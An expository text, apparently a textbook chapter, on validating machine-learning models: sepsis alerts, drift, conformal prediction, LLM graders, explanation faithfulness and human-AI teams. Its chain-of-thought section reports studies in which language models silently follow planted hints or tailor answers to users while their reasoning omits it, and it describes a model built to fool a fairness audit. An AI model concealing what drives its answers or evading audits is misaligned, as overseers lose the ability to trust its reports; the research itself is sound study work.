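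The results per visit may also overstate the model's accuracy. For a patient without sepsis, the usual method takes the highest score of the whole stay, and a short stay offers few chances for a false alarm. At Tufts, the typical patient without sepsis stayed less than five hours, compared with almost seven days for the typical patient with sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. The area under the curve fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the positive predictive value from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every correct one.

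One common remedy is to silence further alerts for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing because it reduces the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated it, the area under the curve fell again, to 0.53. They think early false alarms were silencing the important alerts shortly before sepsis set in. A hospital therefore has to validate the alert rule together with the model.

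### Results for subgroups

The overall figure from Mass General Brigham was 0.89, but the figure for patients admitted to hospital through the emergency department was 0.75. The overall figure is higher because 68% of the visits were by patients the emergency department treated and sent home. The model can easily score a patient with sepsis higher than a patient with a sprained ankle, and the overall figure averages in many such comparisons. The admitted patients are harder to tell apart, and they accounted for about three quarters of the sepsis cases.

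At Tufts, the model performed similarly for men and women and across racial groups, but very differently across age groups. Among people over 69, it flagged about a third of those who didn't have sepsis. Among people under 34, it raised few false alarms but caught only 35% of sepsis cases, compared with 62% overall. The 35% figure is based on 54 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 24% and 49%. Subgroup testing is difficult because a dataset large enough for the whole population may include only a few cases from the group that worries people most.

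A model's measured performance also depends on how the disease is defined. Dutta and colleagues scored the same outputs against three official definitions of sepsis, and the area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital comparing two models with those values can't tell which is better until it knows what each one's evaluators counted as sepsis.

### Monitoring after release

In the spring of 2020, the patients in American hospitals changed within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients because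 they had cancelled routine surgery. Nurses at Michigan complained, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April.

So the staff noticed a flood of alerts, although they hadn't been able to notice the missed cases. The study didn't measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct because the remaining patients were sicker. A hospital can therefore conclude from a change in the alert rate only that it should investigate.

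In the screening service, the hospital could monitor the model's inputs, outputs and results. Tracking an input such as the average brightness of each day's scans would reveal the new scanner on its first morning. The hospital could also track outputs, such as the share of scans flagged. Both measures give early warning because they don't require a diagnosis, but they don't show whether the model is still right. For that, the hospital has to compare the model's outputs with later diagnoses, and a cancer that the model missed may take years to come to light. This is easier for sepsis, which becomes apparent within days. Dutta and colleagues recalculated their model's performance for every week between March and August 2024 and found no drift. However, half a year without a change of equipment or a new epidemic isn't a demanding test.

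A model in use can also change the data later used to judge it. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if a clinician has ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, it may help cause the patient to be labeled a case, and the alert is then counted as correct. The four health systems were already acting on the new model's alerts during the 2026 comparison, so this could have inflated its results, although the rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level. Mass General Brigham and Tufts avoided the problem by running the model without showing staff its scores. A hospital can do this before launch, but afterwards it would have to withhold alerts about some patients.

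### Conformal prediction

The measurements so far describe a model's past performance. Conformal prediction uses similar measurements to attach a guarantee to future outputs. It produces a set of possible answers that is large enough to contain the true answer at least, say, 90% of the time. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction, with the example of a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions from photographs.

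Suppose a trained model gives each possible condition y a probability p(y) for a photograph x. The developers collect n further photographs with known diagnoses, which they did not use in training. These are the calibration cases. For each one they compute a score,

S(x, y) = 1 − p(y),

where y is the true condition. The score is near 0 when the model gave the truth a high probability, and near 1 when the truth came as a surprise. They choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take as their threshold the score at position

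k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

For a new photograph, the set contains every condition whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, k = 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the set includes every condition to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. For a new patient with probabilities of 0.50 for psoriasis, 0.30 for melanoma, 0.15 for eczema and 0.05 for a fungal infection, the set is psoriasis and melanoma. The set will often be larger for a hard photograph than for an easy one, because the model spreads its probability over several conditions when the photograph is hard.

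The guarantee follows from ranking the new patient's score for the true condition among the 99 calibration scores, from smallest to largest. If the new patient is no different in kind from the calibration patients, this score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. The set contains the true condition whenever the score is among the 90 smallest, which has at least a 90% chance of happening.

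The guarantee holds even if the model is bad or its probabilities are poorly calibrated. But a bad model produces large sets, and a set that listed every known condition would satisfy the guarantee and give the doctor no information. Finding out whether people make better decisions with such sets requires experiments with people.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the 100 cases wouldn't change their joint probability. Distribution shift violates this assumption. If the calibration photographs came from a clinic's camera and the new ones come from patients' phones, the new scores may tend to be higher, and the sets may contain the correct answer only 75% of the time. Some variants of the method address shift by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Others adjust the threshold as results arrive, which makes the method a form of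 monitoring.

The 90% is also an average over all patients. Suppose that 900 patients have light skin and 100 have dark skin, and that the sets contain the true condition for 846 of the first group and 54 of the second. Overall coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but it is 94% for patients with light skin and 54% for patients with dark skin. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers describe the guarantee as applying to each patient. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every patient without further assumptions about the data.

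Developers can promise 90% coverage for groups that they name in advance, most simply by calculating a separate threshold for each group. This takes more data, because getting 99 calibration cases from a group that makes up a tenth of the patients would require about 990 cases in all. Coverage also depends on which cases happen to be in the calibration sample. With 99 cases, the true coverage will typically be within about 3 percentage points of 90%, and reducing that to 0.3 points takes a hundred times as many cases.

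### Validating a model that grades free text

A computer can score a diagnosis against an answer key, but not a paragraph of medical advice, which can be good in many different ways. Experts can read the advice and judge it, but this is slow and expensive. Sánchez cites a study in which clinicians judged short teaching descriptions of 184 diseases written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They found 103 descriptions sufficient (56.0%), 52 partly deficient (28.3%) and 29 inadequate (15.8%).

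To assess thousands of texts, developers often have a second language model grade each one against a list of criteria. The grader's own errors are unknown, so it needs validation too. Experts label a sample of texts without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the developers compare the two. If the developers adjust the grader's instructions to improve the match, they have to measure the final agreement on texts they didn't use for the adjustment.

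Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose a grader called all 184 descriptions sufficient. It would agree with the clinicians 56% of the time without having judged anything. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two raters would reach if each handed out verdicts at random in their usual proportions. For this grader, chance agreement is also 56%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

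Even kappa can hide a serious fault. A better grader could match the clinicians on every sufficient and every partly deficient description, but call all 29 inadequate ones sufficient. It would agree with them on 155 of 184 descriptions, or 84%. Chance agreement would be 48%, so kappa would be about 0.70, which many researchers would consider good. Yet the grader would have missed every text that might harm a student's understanding. As with the sepsis model, the evaluation should report how many of the inadequate texts the grader caught and how many of its warnings were correct.

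The experts' labels are open to question too. If two clinicians working independently agree on only 75% of the texts, a grader that agrees with each of them on 75% is doing about as well as a third clinician would, and a much higher figure would be suspicious. Developers therefore need at least two experts to label each text in the sample.

A grader can also become unreliable without changing. If it tends to give long answers higher marks, and developers use those marks to train the next version of their model, the answers will get longer and the marks will rise whether or not the advice improves. The new answers will then differ from those the experts labelled. Because of this distribution shift, the developers need new expert labels before they can trust the marks.

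## Testing whether explanations describe the model

An explanation could reveal that the screening model relies on one clinic's mark, but only if it is faithful to the model. Researchers can test this by experimenting on the model, without asking anyone whether the explanation sounds convincing.

### Shapley values

Many explanations give each input, or feature, a share of the credit for a prediction. One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a team's earnings among its players. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes it as an average over orderings. A program adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

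Suppose a lender's model estimates the risk that a borrower will default. Feature a is a missed payment and feature b is a recent change of job. The estimate is 10% with neither, 30% with a alone, 20% with b alone and 60% with both. For a borrower with both, the features can be added in two orders.

| Order | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| b, then a | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
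| Average | 30 | 20 |

The starting value is 10. Alone, a adds 20 and b adds 10. Combining them adds another 20, which the Shapley value splits equally. So a receives 30 and b receives 20, and adding these to the starting value gives the prediction of 60.

Without the missed payment, the borrower's estimate would fall from 60 to 20, a drop of 40 rather than 30. For a borrower who hasn't changed jobs, the missed payment makes a difference of 20. The 30 is the average of these two differences, and the missed payment doesn't make a difference of 30 for any borrower.

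The number also does not measure the effect of a missed payment on the real risk of default. If a clerk deleted the missed payment from the record, the model's estimate would fall, but the borrower would be no better able to repay. Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most such methods measure associations. Interpreting the results as causal requires assumptions about how the data arose that researchers rarely state and that seldom hold.

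### What it means to leave a feature out

In the example, leaving out a feature meant replacing it with a fixed reference value, such as a clean record or a steady job. Programs often average over many people instead, in one of two ways. The interventional version replaces the missing feature with values drawn from the whole population, regardless of the remaining features. The conditional version averages only over people who have the same values for the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

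Suppose the lender's data contain a third feature, c, that always has the same value as b. Kumar and colleagues show that counting such a copy as a separate feature changes the shares the conditional version assigns. With the numbers above, a's share rises from 30 to 33.3, b's falls from 20 to 8.3, and c also gets 8.3, even though the model's predictions for real borrowers stay the same. If b were a borrower's ethnic group and c a postcode that matched it perfectly, an auditor could report 20 or 8.3 for ethnicity, depending on whether she had counted the postcode as a feature.

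The conditional version can also give a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores, because knowing the postcode reveals the ethnic group. The interventional version would give the ignored feature a score of zero. *Null importance* (2026) points out that the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on which version is used. Some auditors would want the conditional version because it can expose a feature that stands in for a forbidden one, while a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses would want the interventional version.

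But the interventional version feeds the model impossible cases, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the model's outputs for these cases affect the explanation. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack from 2020 that exploits this. The attackers built a model that discriminated against a protected group on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones. KernelSHAP, a popular program for estimating Shapley values, then produced explanations that made the model look fair.

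### Surrogates, saliency maps and counterfactuals

LIME explains a prediction by making many slightly altered copies of the case, running the model on each, and fitting a simpler model, a weighted sum, to the results, with the closest copies counting most. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and they depend on how much the copies differ from the original case. For example, suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who earns less than 30,000 euros, and an applicant earns 35,000. Income will seem irrelevant if the copies have incomes between 33,000 and 37,000, but decisive if the range is 20,000 to 50,000.

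A saliency map marks the parts of an image that matter to a prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's total by how much that pixel differs from the reference. If the reference is a black image, black pixels score zero, so a map of a scan can't highlight a completely black patch.

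A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 25%. The borrower with both features would have got the loan without the missed payment, because the estimated risk would have been 20%, but not without the change of job, because it would have been 30%. This answers the question the Shapley value left open, at least about the model's decision. But there may be many such changes, and a program can propose one that no borrower could make, such as being ten years older.

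A model simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a weighted sum of a few items, is its own explanation. That explanation is faithful because the steps a person reads are the steps the computer carries out.

### Randomising the model

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back towards the input. After each step they produced the saliency maps again and compared them with the originals.

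When the researchers randomised parts of the network, the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, a method that highlights broad regions, changed as they should. The maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM did not change, however much of the network was randomised. Guided BackProp is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the classifier. They looked convincing because a person would expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline.

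In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance at labelling new images, but Guided BackProp still highlighted most of each handwritten digit.

For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how they compared the maps. The bird remained visible after they had randomised many layers. But each highlighted pixel has a sign, positive if it counts for the label and negative if it counts against it. When they included the signs in the comparison, the maps lost their similarity to the original almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

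*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's results depend on the images and the task. If an image contains one object on a plain background, even a random network's map may outline the object, because there is nothing else to outline. On purpose-built images with several objects, plain gradients and Guided BackProp both passed, so Guided BackProp's 2018 failure doesn't prove that it is useless everywhere.

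Researchers still use the original procedure. For instance, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, an image classifier designed to be interpretable, and the maps changed substantially. Passing only rules out maps that ignore the model. A map could change with every weight and still highlight the wrong things.

### Planting a known cause

A stricter test compares the map with a known right answer. Nobody knows which pixels in a real scan determined the output, so researchers build a task in which they do know. In the 2021 experiments, some images contained both a digit and a shape. Researchers trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. A faithful map should highlight the digit for the first model and the shape for the second, even though both receive the same image. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label, and they differed visibly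 from those of a random network.

The hospital could run a similar test by adding a small mark to the training scans of people with cancer. It would first check that the model's estimates fall when it removes the mark, which would confirm that the model uses it. Then it would check whether the explanations highlight the mark. It would also train a second model on scans where the mark appears at random, to see whether the explanations highlight the mark even when the model ignores it.

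Some tests use a model built to rely on an obvious cue, such as a bright mark, and check whether the explanation method finds it. Passing such a test is weak evidence that the method would find the cues a real model uses, since a real model may combine hundreds of faint ones.

### Measuring disagreement between methods

When the correct explanation is unknown, researchers can still compare methods with one another. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Two methods that rank four features 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 4, 3 have a correlation of 0.6, so the methods in the study typically disagreed more than these two do.

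Better software won't remove all disagreement between feature attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no such method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties. Methods often disagree because they answer different questions, as the two versions of the Shapley value do, and it may then make no sense to ask which one is right. Agreement doesn't prove that methods are faithful to the model either, since Guided BackProp agrees well with an edge detector, which doesn't use the model.

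Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers publish their assumptions with every explanation, including the reference and the treatment of missing features. In the lender's case, this would at least prevent someone from choosing between 20 and 8.3 after seeing which looks better.

### The case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can understand instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If a simple model explained an opaque one perfectly, she reasoned, nobody would need the opaque one. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person who receives it can't tell whether her case is one of them. If the simple model matches a lender's opaque model for 90% of applicants, one applicant in ten gets an explanation based on a model that would have made a different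 decision.

Rudin also argued, contrary to common belief, that readable models are usually about as accurate as other models when the data are a table of meaningful items, such as age and number of previous arrests. Her best-known example is a list of three short rules about age, sex and criminal record. It predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial product whose formula is secret.

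In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia with a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus some for pairs of features. It did slightly better than a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. Because the researchers could read the curves, they noticed that the model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Those patients had died less often because hospitals gave them more intensive care, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have harmed these patients.

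One reply is that these examples all use tables. A pixel or letter has no meaning on its own, and no short list of rules about pixels finds tumours. Researchers do build more interpretable models for images, such as HiT, but a person can't read one from beginning to end as she can read three rules. Accuracy also matters. If a readable screening model found 75 of the 100 cancers instead of 80, five more people would go undiagnosed, and they might prefer the opaque model.

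Version 2 of the Epic sepsis model, which uses trees, outperformed version 1, which used a weighted sum. But Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and allowed local tuning, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the trees. A fair test of whether a readable model is less accurate would train a readable and an opaque model on the same data with the same labels. A lender or hospital can run this test itself before choosing a model, and if the readable model does as well, there is little reason to accept the opaque one.

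The Epic case also supports a different objection, that a model's simple form isn't enough to expose its faults. Version 1 was simple, but a list of its weights would not have shown its main fault, the choice of billing codes as the target. Experts found the asthma fault because they read the model and knew enough medicine to be surprised.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

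Many recent language models explain their answers by first writing out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning. Developers read these passages to look for errors or misconduct, but the passages are also model output, so they may leave out things that influenced the answer.

In the usual test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026) ran this test in *Lie to Me* on 12 models with public weights, using 498 exam questions. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third presented it as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

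The five kinds of hint given as added text changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model used as the judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. In the other 3,115 cases, the hint appeared to change the answer without being acknowledged. These cases made up about one in ten of all runs with such hints.

| Model | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and three other judges |
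|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

A model's size was a poor predictor of how often it acknowledged hints. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged the unauthorised answer key in 79% of cases, but the supposed earlier conversation in only 36%.

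The choice of judge also made a large difference. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. One method first searched for telltale words and counted any match as an acknowledgement, while the other used Claude Sonnet 4 to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model mentioned the professor in passing and then argued for his answer on other grounds, the word search could count that as an acknowledgement when Claude Sonnet 4 would not. For the professor hint, the rate was 97% with the word search and 54% with Claude Sonnet 4. Young didn't compare the automated judges with human labels, so it isn't clear which is more accurate. His hints were also blunter than those in some earlier tests, which may have made models more likely to mention them.

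A user who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the answers.

### Hints that arrive through tools

Language models increasingly work as agents that read email, files and web pages, so they can be influenced by more than the user's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with public weights, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. They gave each model a contested question, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's own views. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the views. It appeared, with the same wording, either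 in the user's message or as the result of a tool call.

When an answer matched the user's views, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded this less often when the evidence came through a tool than in a message, and also when they had to infer the views. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Coincidence is unlikely to explain a gap that appears in every model, though some of the answers may have matched by chance, since the experiment doesn't establish the cause of each one.

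Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. Telling them to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed it in seven models. In Qwen 3.5, however, the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded tailoring became more common when the evidence was in the user's message, so the change was hardly an improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

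### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text can't list everything that influenced a computation spread over billions of parameters, but the steps it does list may still have contributed to the answer.

One test used three small models whose reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of cases. Replacing the reasoning with three dots often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases in one setting. Where the answer changed, the written steps had affected it, even though they didn't mention the hint.

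They also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that Google's Gemma 3 4B would mention the hint at least once in 16 attempts was close to 90%. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign of incompleteness. It is less reassuring for someone who monitors a working system and sees only one passage per answer. If each attempt had just a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in hidden data tags or visual markers.

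Explanations are sometimes unfaithful even without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to standard test questions. A model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, and give a plausible argument each time. The two arguments can't both reflect a consistent belief about the rivers. Models trained to reason at length did better, but their explanations were still not entirely faithful.

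### Predicting the model from its explanation

Another test asks how useful an explanation is for predicting what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved,

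gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models helped with predicting the models' behaviour, with gains between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation of its own answer contains some information that an outsider can't work out from the answer. But an explanation can help with prediction by stating a rule that fits the model's behaviour, even if the model doesn't use that rule to compute its answers. The predictors were also language models, so the test didn't measure whether explanations help people make better decisions.

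Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

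## When human and machine judgement can together beat either alone

Complementarity means that a person and a machine together are more accurate than either alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat it as a yes-or-no property, so a team has it if it makes even slightly fewer errors than its better member. A hospital may accept a team that only improves on its human readers. If readers alone are right on 70% of scans, a model on 80% and readers with the model on 75%, patients are better off than with readers alone, but would be better off still if the model decided alone. Most experiments in which people receive machine advice have not found complementarity, and the theory helps explain why.

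### Counting overrides

Suppose the hospital tests its reader and its model on 1,000 difficult scans with known diagnoses. The reader judges each scan alone, then sees the model's answer and makes a final decision. Her first judgement is right on 850 scans, and the model is right on 900. Both are right on 790, only the model on 110, only the reader on 60, and neither on 40.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts such cases into eight patterns, according to whether the person's first judgement, the machine's output and the final decision are each right. The table applies these patterns to two possible results of the hospital's test. In both, the reader keeps her answer in 40 of the 60 cases where only she is right. She wrongly overrides the model 30 times in result A and 50 times in result B.

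| Reader at first | Model | Final decision | What happened | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Followed a correct agreed answer | 790 | 790 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Rejected a correct agreed answer | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct override | 40 | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong switch to the model | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switch to the model | 80 | 60 |
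| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong override | 30 | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Rejected a wrong agreed answer | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Followed a wrong agreed answer | 40 | 40 |
| **Correct final decisions** | | | | **910** | **890** |

This reader always follows an answer on which she and the model agree, so her final decision can differ from the model's only when she overrides it. Each correct override adds one to the model's 900 correct answers, and each wrong override subtracts one:

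team's correct decisions = model's correct answers + correct overrides − wrong overrides.

That gives 900 + 40 − 30 = 910 in result A and 900 + 40 − 50 = 890 in result B. The team beats the model only if more than half of the overrides are correct. By the same reasoning,

team's correct decisions = reader's correct answers + correct switches − wrong switches,

which gives 850 + 80 − 20 = 910 in result A. The team beats the reader only if more than half of her switches to the model's answer are correct. Complementarity requires both conditions, but a team that beats the more accurate member automatically beats the other.

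The condition on overrides is hard to meet when the model is better than the reader. They disagree on 170 scans, and she is right on only 60 (35%) of them. If she settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, she would make about 30 correct overrides and 55 wrong ones, and the team would be right on 875 scans. To beat the model, she needs some way to tell which disagreements are the model's mistakes, such as a note about surgery in the patient's file.

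Appropriate reliance on a machine, as researchers often measure it, doesn't guarantee complementarity. Campagner and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if people accept correct advice more often than they reject it, and reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. In result B, the reader accepts correct advice in 60 disagreements and rejects it in 50. She rejects wrong advice in 40 and accepts it in 20. She meets both conditions, but the team is still less accurate than the model.

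### Errors that both make

Even a reader who resolved every disagreement correctly would be right on only 960 scans, because she and the model are both wrong on the other 40. This maximum depends on how much their errors overlap. In each row of the next table, the reader alone is still right on 850 scans and the model alone on 900.

| How the errors overlap | Both wrong | Only the reader right | Highest possible score |
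|---|---|---|---|
| No shared errors | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Independent errors | 15 | 85 | 985 |
| The hospital's test | 40 | 60 | 960 |
| The reader makes all the model's errors | 100 | 0 | 900 |

If the errors were independent, the reader would be wrong on 15% of the model's 100 errors, or 15 scans. In the test she is wrong on 40 of them, so the errors are positively correlated. This could be because blurred scans are hard for both, or because the model learned from labels supplied by the same readers. In the last row, no override can be correct, so the reader can match the model only by always following it.

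People can also overestimate how much a machine's advice adds when it rests on evidence they have already seen. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat a machine's recommendation as independent of what they already know, which psychologists call correlation neglect. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 4, and a blood test multiplies the odds by 4. The doctor reads the test and correctly raises her estimate to 50%. A machine that has read only the same test then recommends treatment. If she counts this as new evidence and multiplies the odds by 4 again, she wrongly arrives at 80%.

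In this model, the net benefit of advice is the value of the information it adds minus the harm from using it badly. When the doctor and the machine share little evidence, advice helps even doctors who ignore the overlap, until the machine becomes so accurate that it does better alone. When the overlap is moderate, advice from a weak machine makes the doctor worse, and only a stronger machine makes the pair better than either alone. When the overlap is large, the doctor alone does best until the machine improves enough to do better alone, and combining them is never best. These results come from mathematics, not from observing doctors, but they show how accurate advice can make a person's judgement worse.

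A team can exceed the ceiling in the table if it sometimes rejects an answer on which both members agree, which makes sense when the two have different evidence. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and doctors treat it if its probability is above 50%. The doctor's examination multiplies the odds by 15, which raises the probability to 13%. The machine's separate evidence does the same. Either alone would advise against treatment, but their combined evidence raises the probability to 69%. A doctor who sees only the machine's "no" can't work out the combined probability, so the machine should report its own probability.

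When a team rejects answers that the human and machine agree on, it risks rejecting correct ones. Campagner and colleagues prove a general condition that accounts for this risk. For the team to beat either alone, the surplus of correct over wrong overrides and the surplus of correct over wrong switches must each exceed the number of correct agreed answers the team rejects minus the number of wrong ones it rejects.

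### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to data from seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians first made a diagnosis alone, then saw a machine's output and made a final decision. The studies of spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions used real tools, while the other five used simulated advice.

| Task | Clinicians at first | Machine | Final decision | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides |
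|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart rhythms on ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation, capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions on video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

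In the last three studies, the clinicians were more accurate than the machine, and the team beat both. The machine was more accurate in the first four, where the team improved on the clinicians but did worse than the machine, and wrong overrides outnumbered correct ones. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap", in which a machine with a strong advantage can prevent complementarity if people fail to spot its errors. They suggest that people come to rely too much on such a machine and stop correcting it.

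Their own counts suggest instead that the clinicians in the four failures relied on the machine too little. When only the clinicians were right, they kept their answer in 85% to 91% of cases, but when only the machine was right, they switched to its answer in just 16% to 41%. Encouraging them to trust their own judgement more would probably have lowered their accuracy.

The colitis study supports this reading. Its clinicians switched to the machine's correct answer only 34% of the time, the same share as in the capsule endoscopy study, yet the team of clinicians and machine succeeded. When clinicians rarely change their answers, the team will be about as accurate as they are alone, so it is likely to beat the machine only where the clinicians were already more accurate. In the X-ray and colorectal studies, clinicians switched to the machine's correct answer about 80% of the time, and the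 gains were larger.

The seven studies involved different tasks and people, so comparing them can't establish a cause. Making clinicians commit to an answer first may also have made them reluctant to change it. Some of the improvement may be due to a second look, since in the colorectal study the final decision was right 245 times when both the clinician's first answer and the machine's were wrong. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a control group that looked twice without the machine's advice. The largest gain, for spinal fractures, comes from a study with only 12 images.

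### Limits on fixed rules

If people resolve disagreements badly, a hospital might prefer a formula that combines the person's judgement with the machine's. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, studied what such formulas can achieve. They divide cases into types, and the person and the machine each have a constant average error on each type. They assume that the combined error for a type depends only on those two errors and lies between them, so it is a weighted average of the two, with weight w on the person's error.

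Under these assumptions, a fixed weight w on the person's judgement cannot produce complementarity. If the person's average error is H and the machine's is A, the combined error is wH + (1 − w)A, which can't be lower than both H and A. Complementarity is also impossible if either the person or the machine is at least as good as the other on every type of case.

In one example, doctors and a machine grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and errors are measured in grades. The patients are split equally between two types.

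| | Doctor's error | Machine's error | Weight on doctor | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

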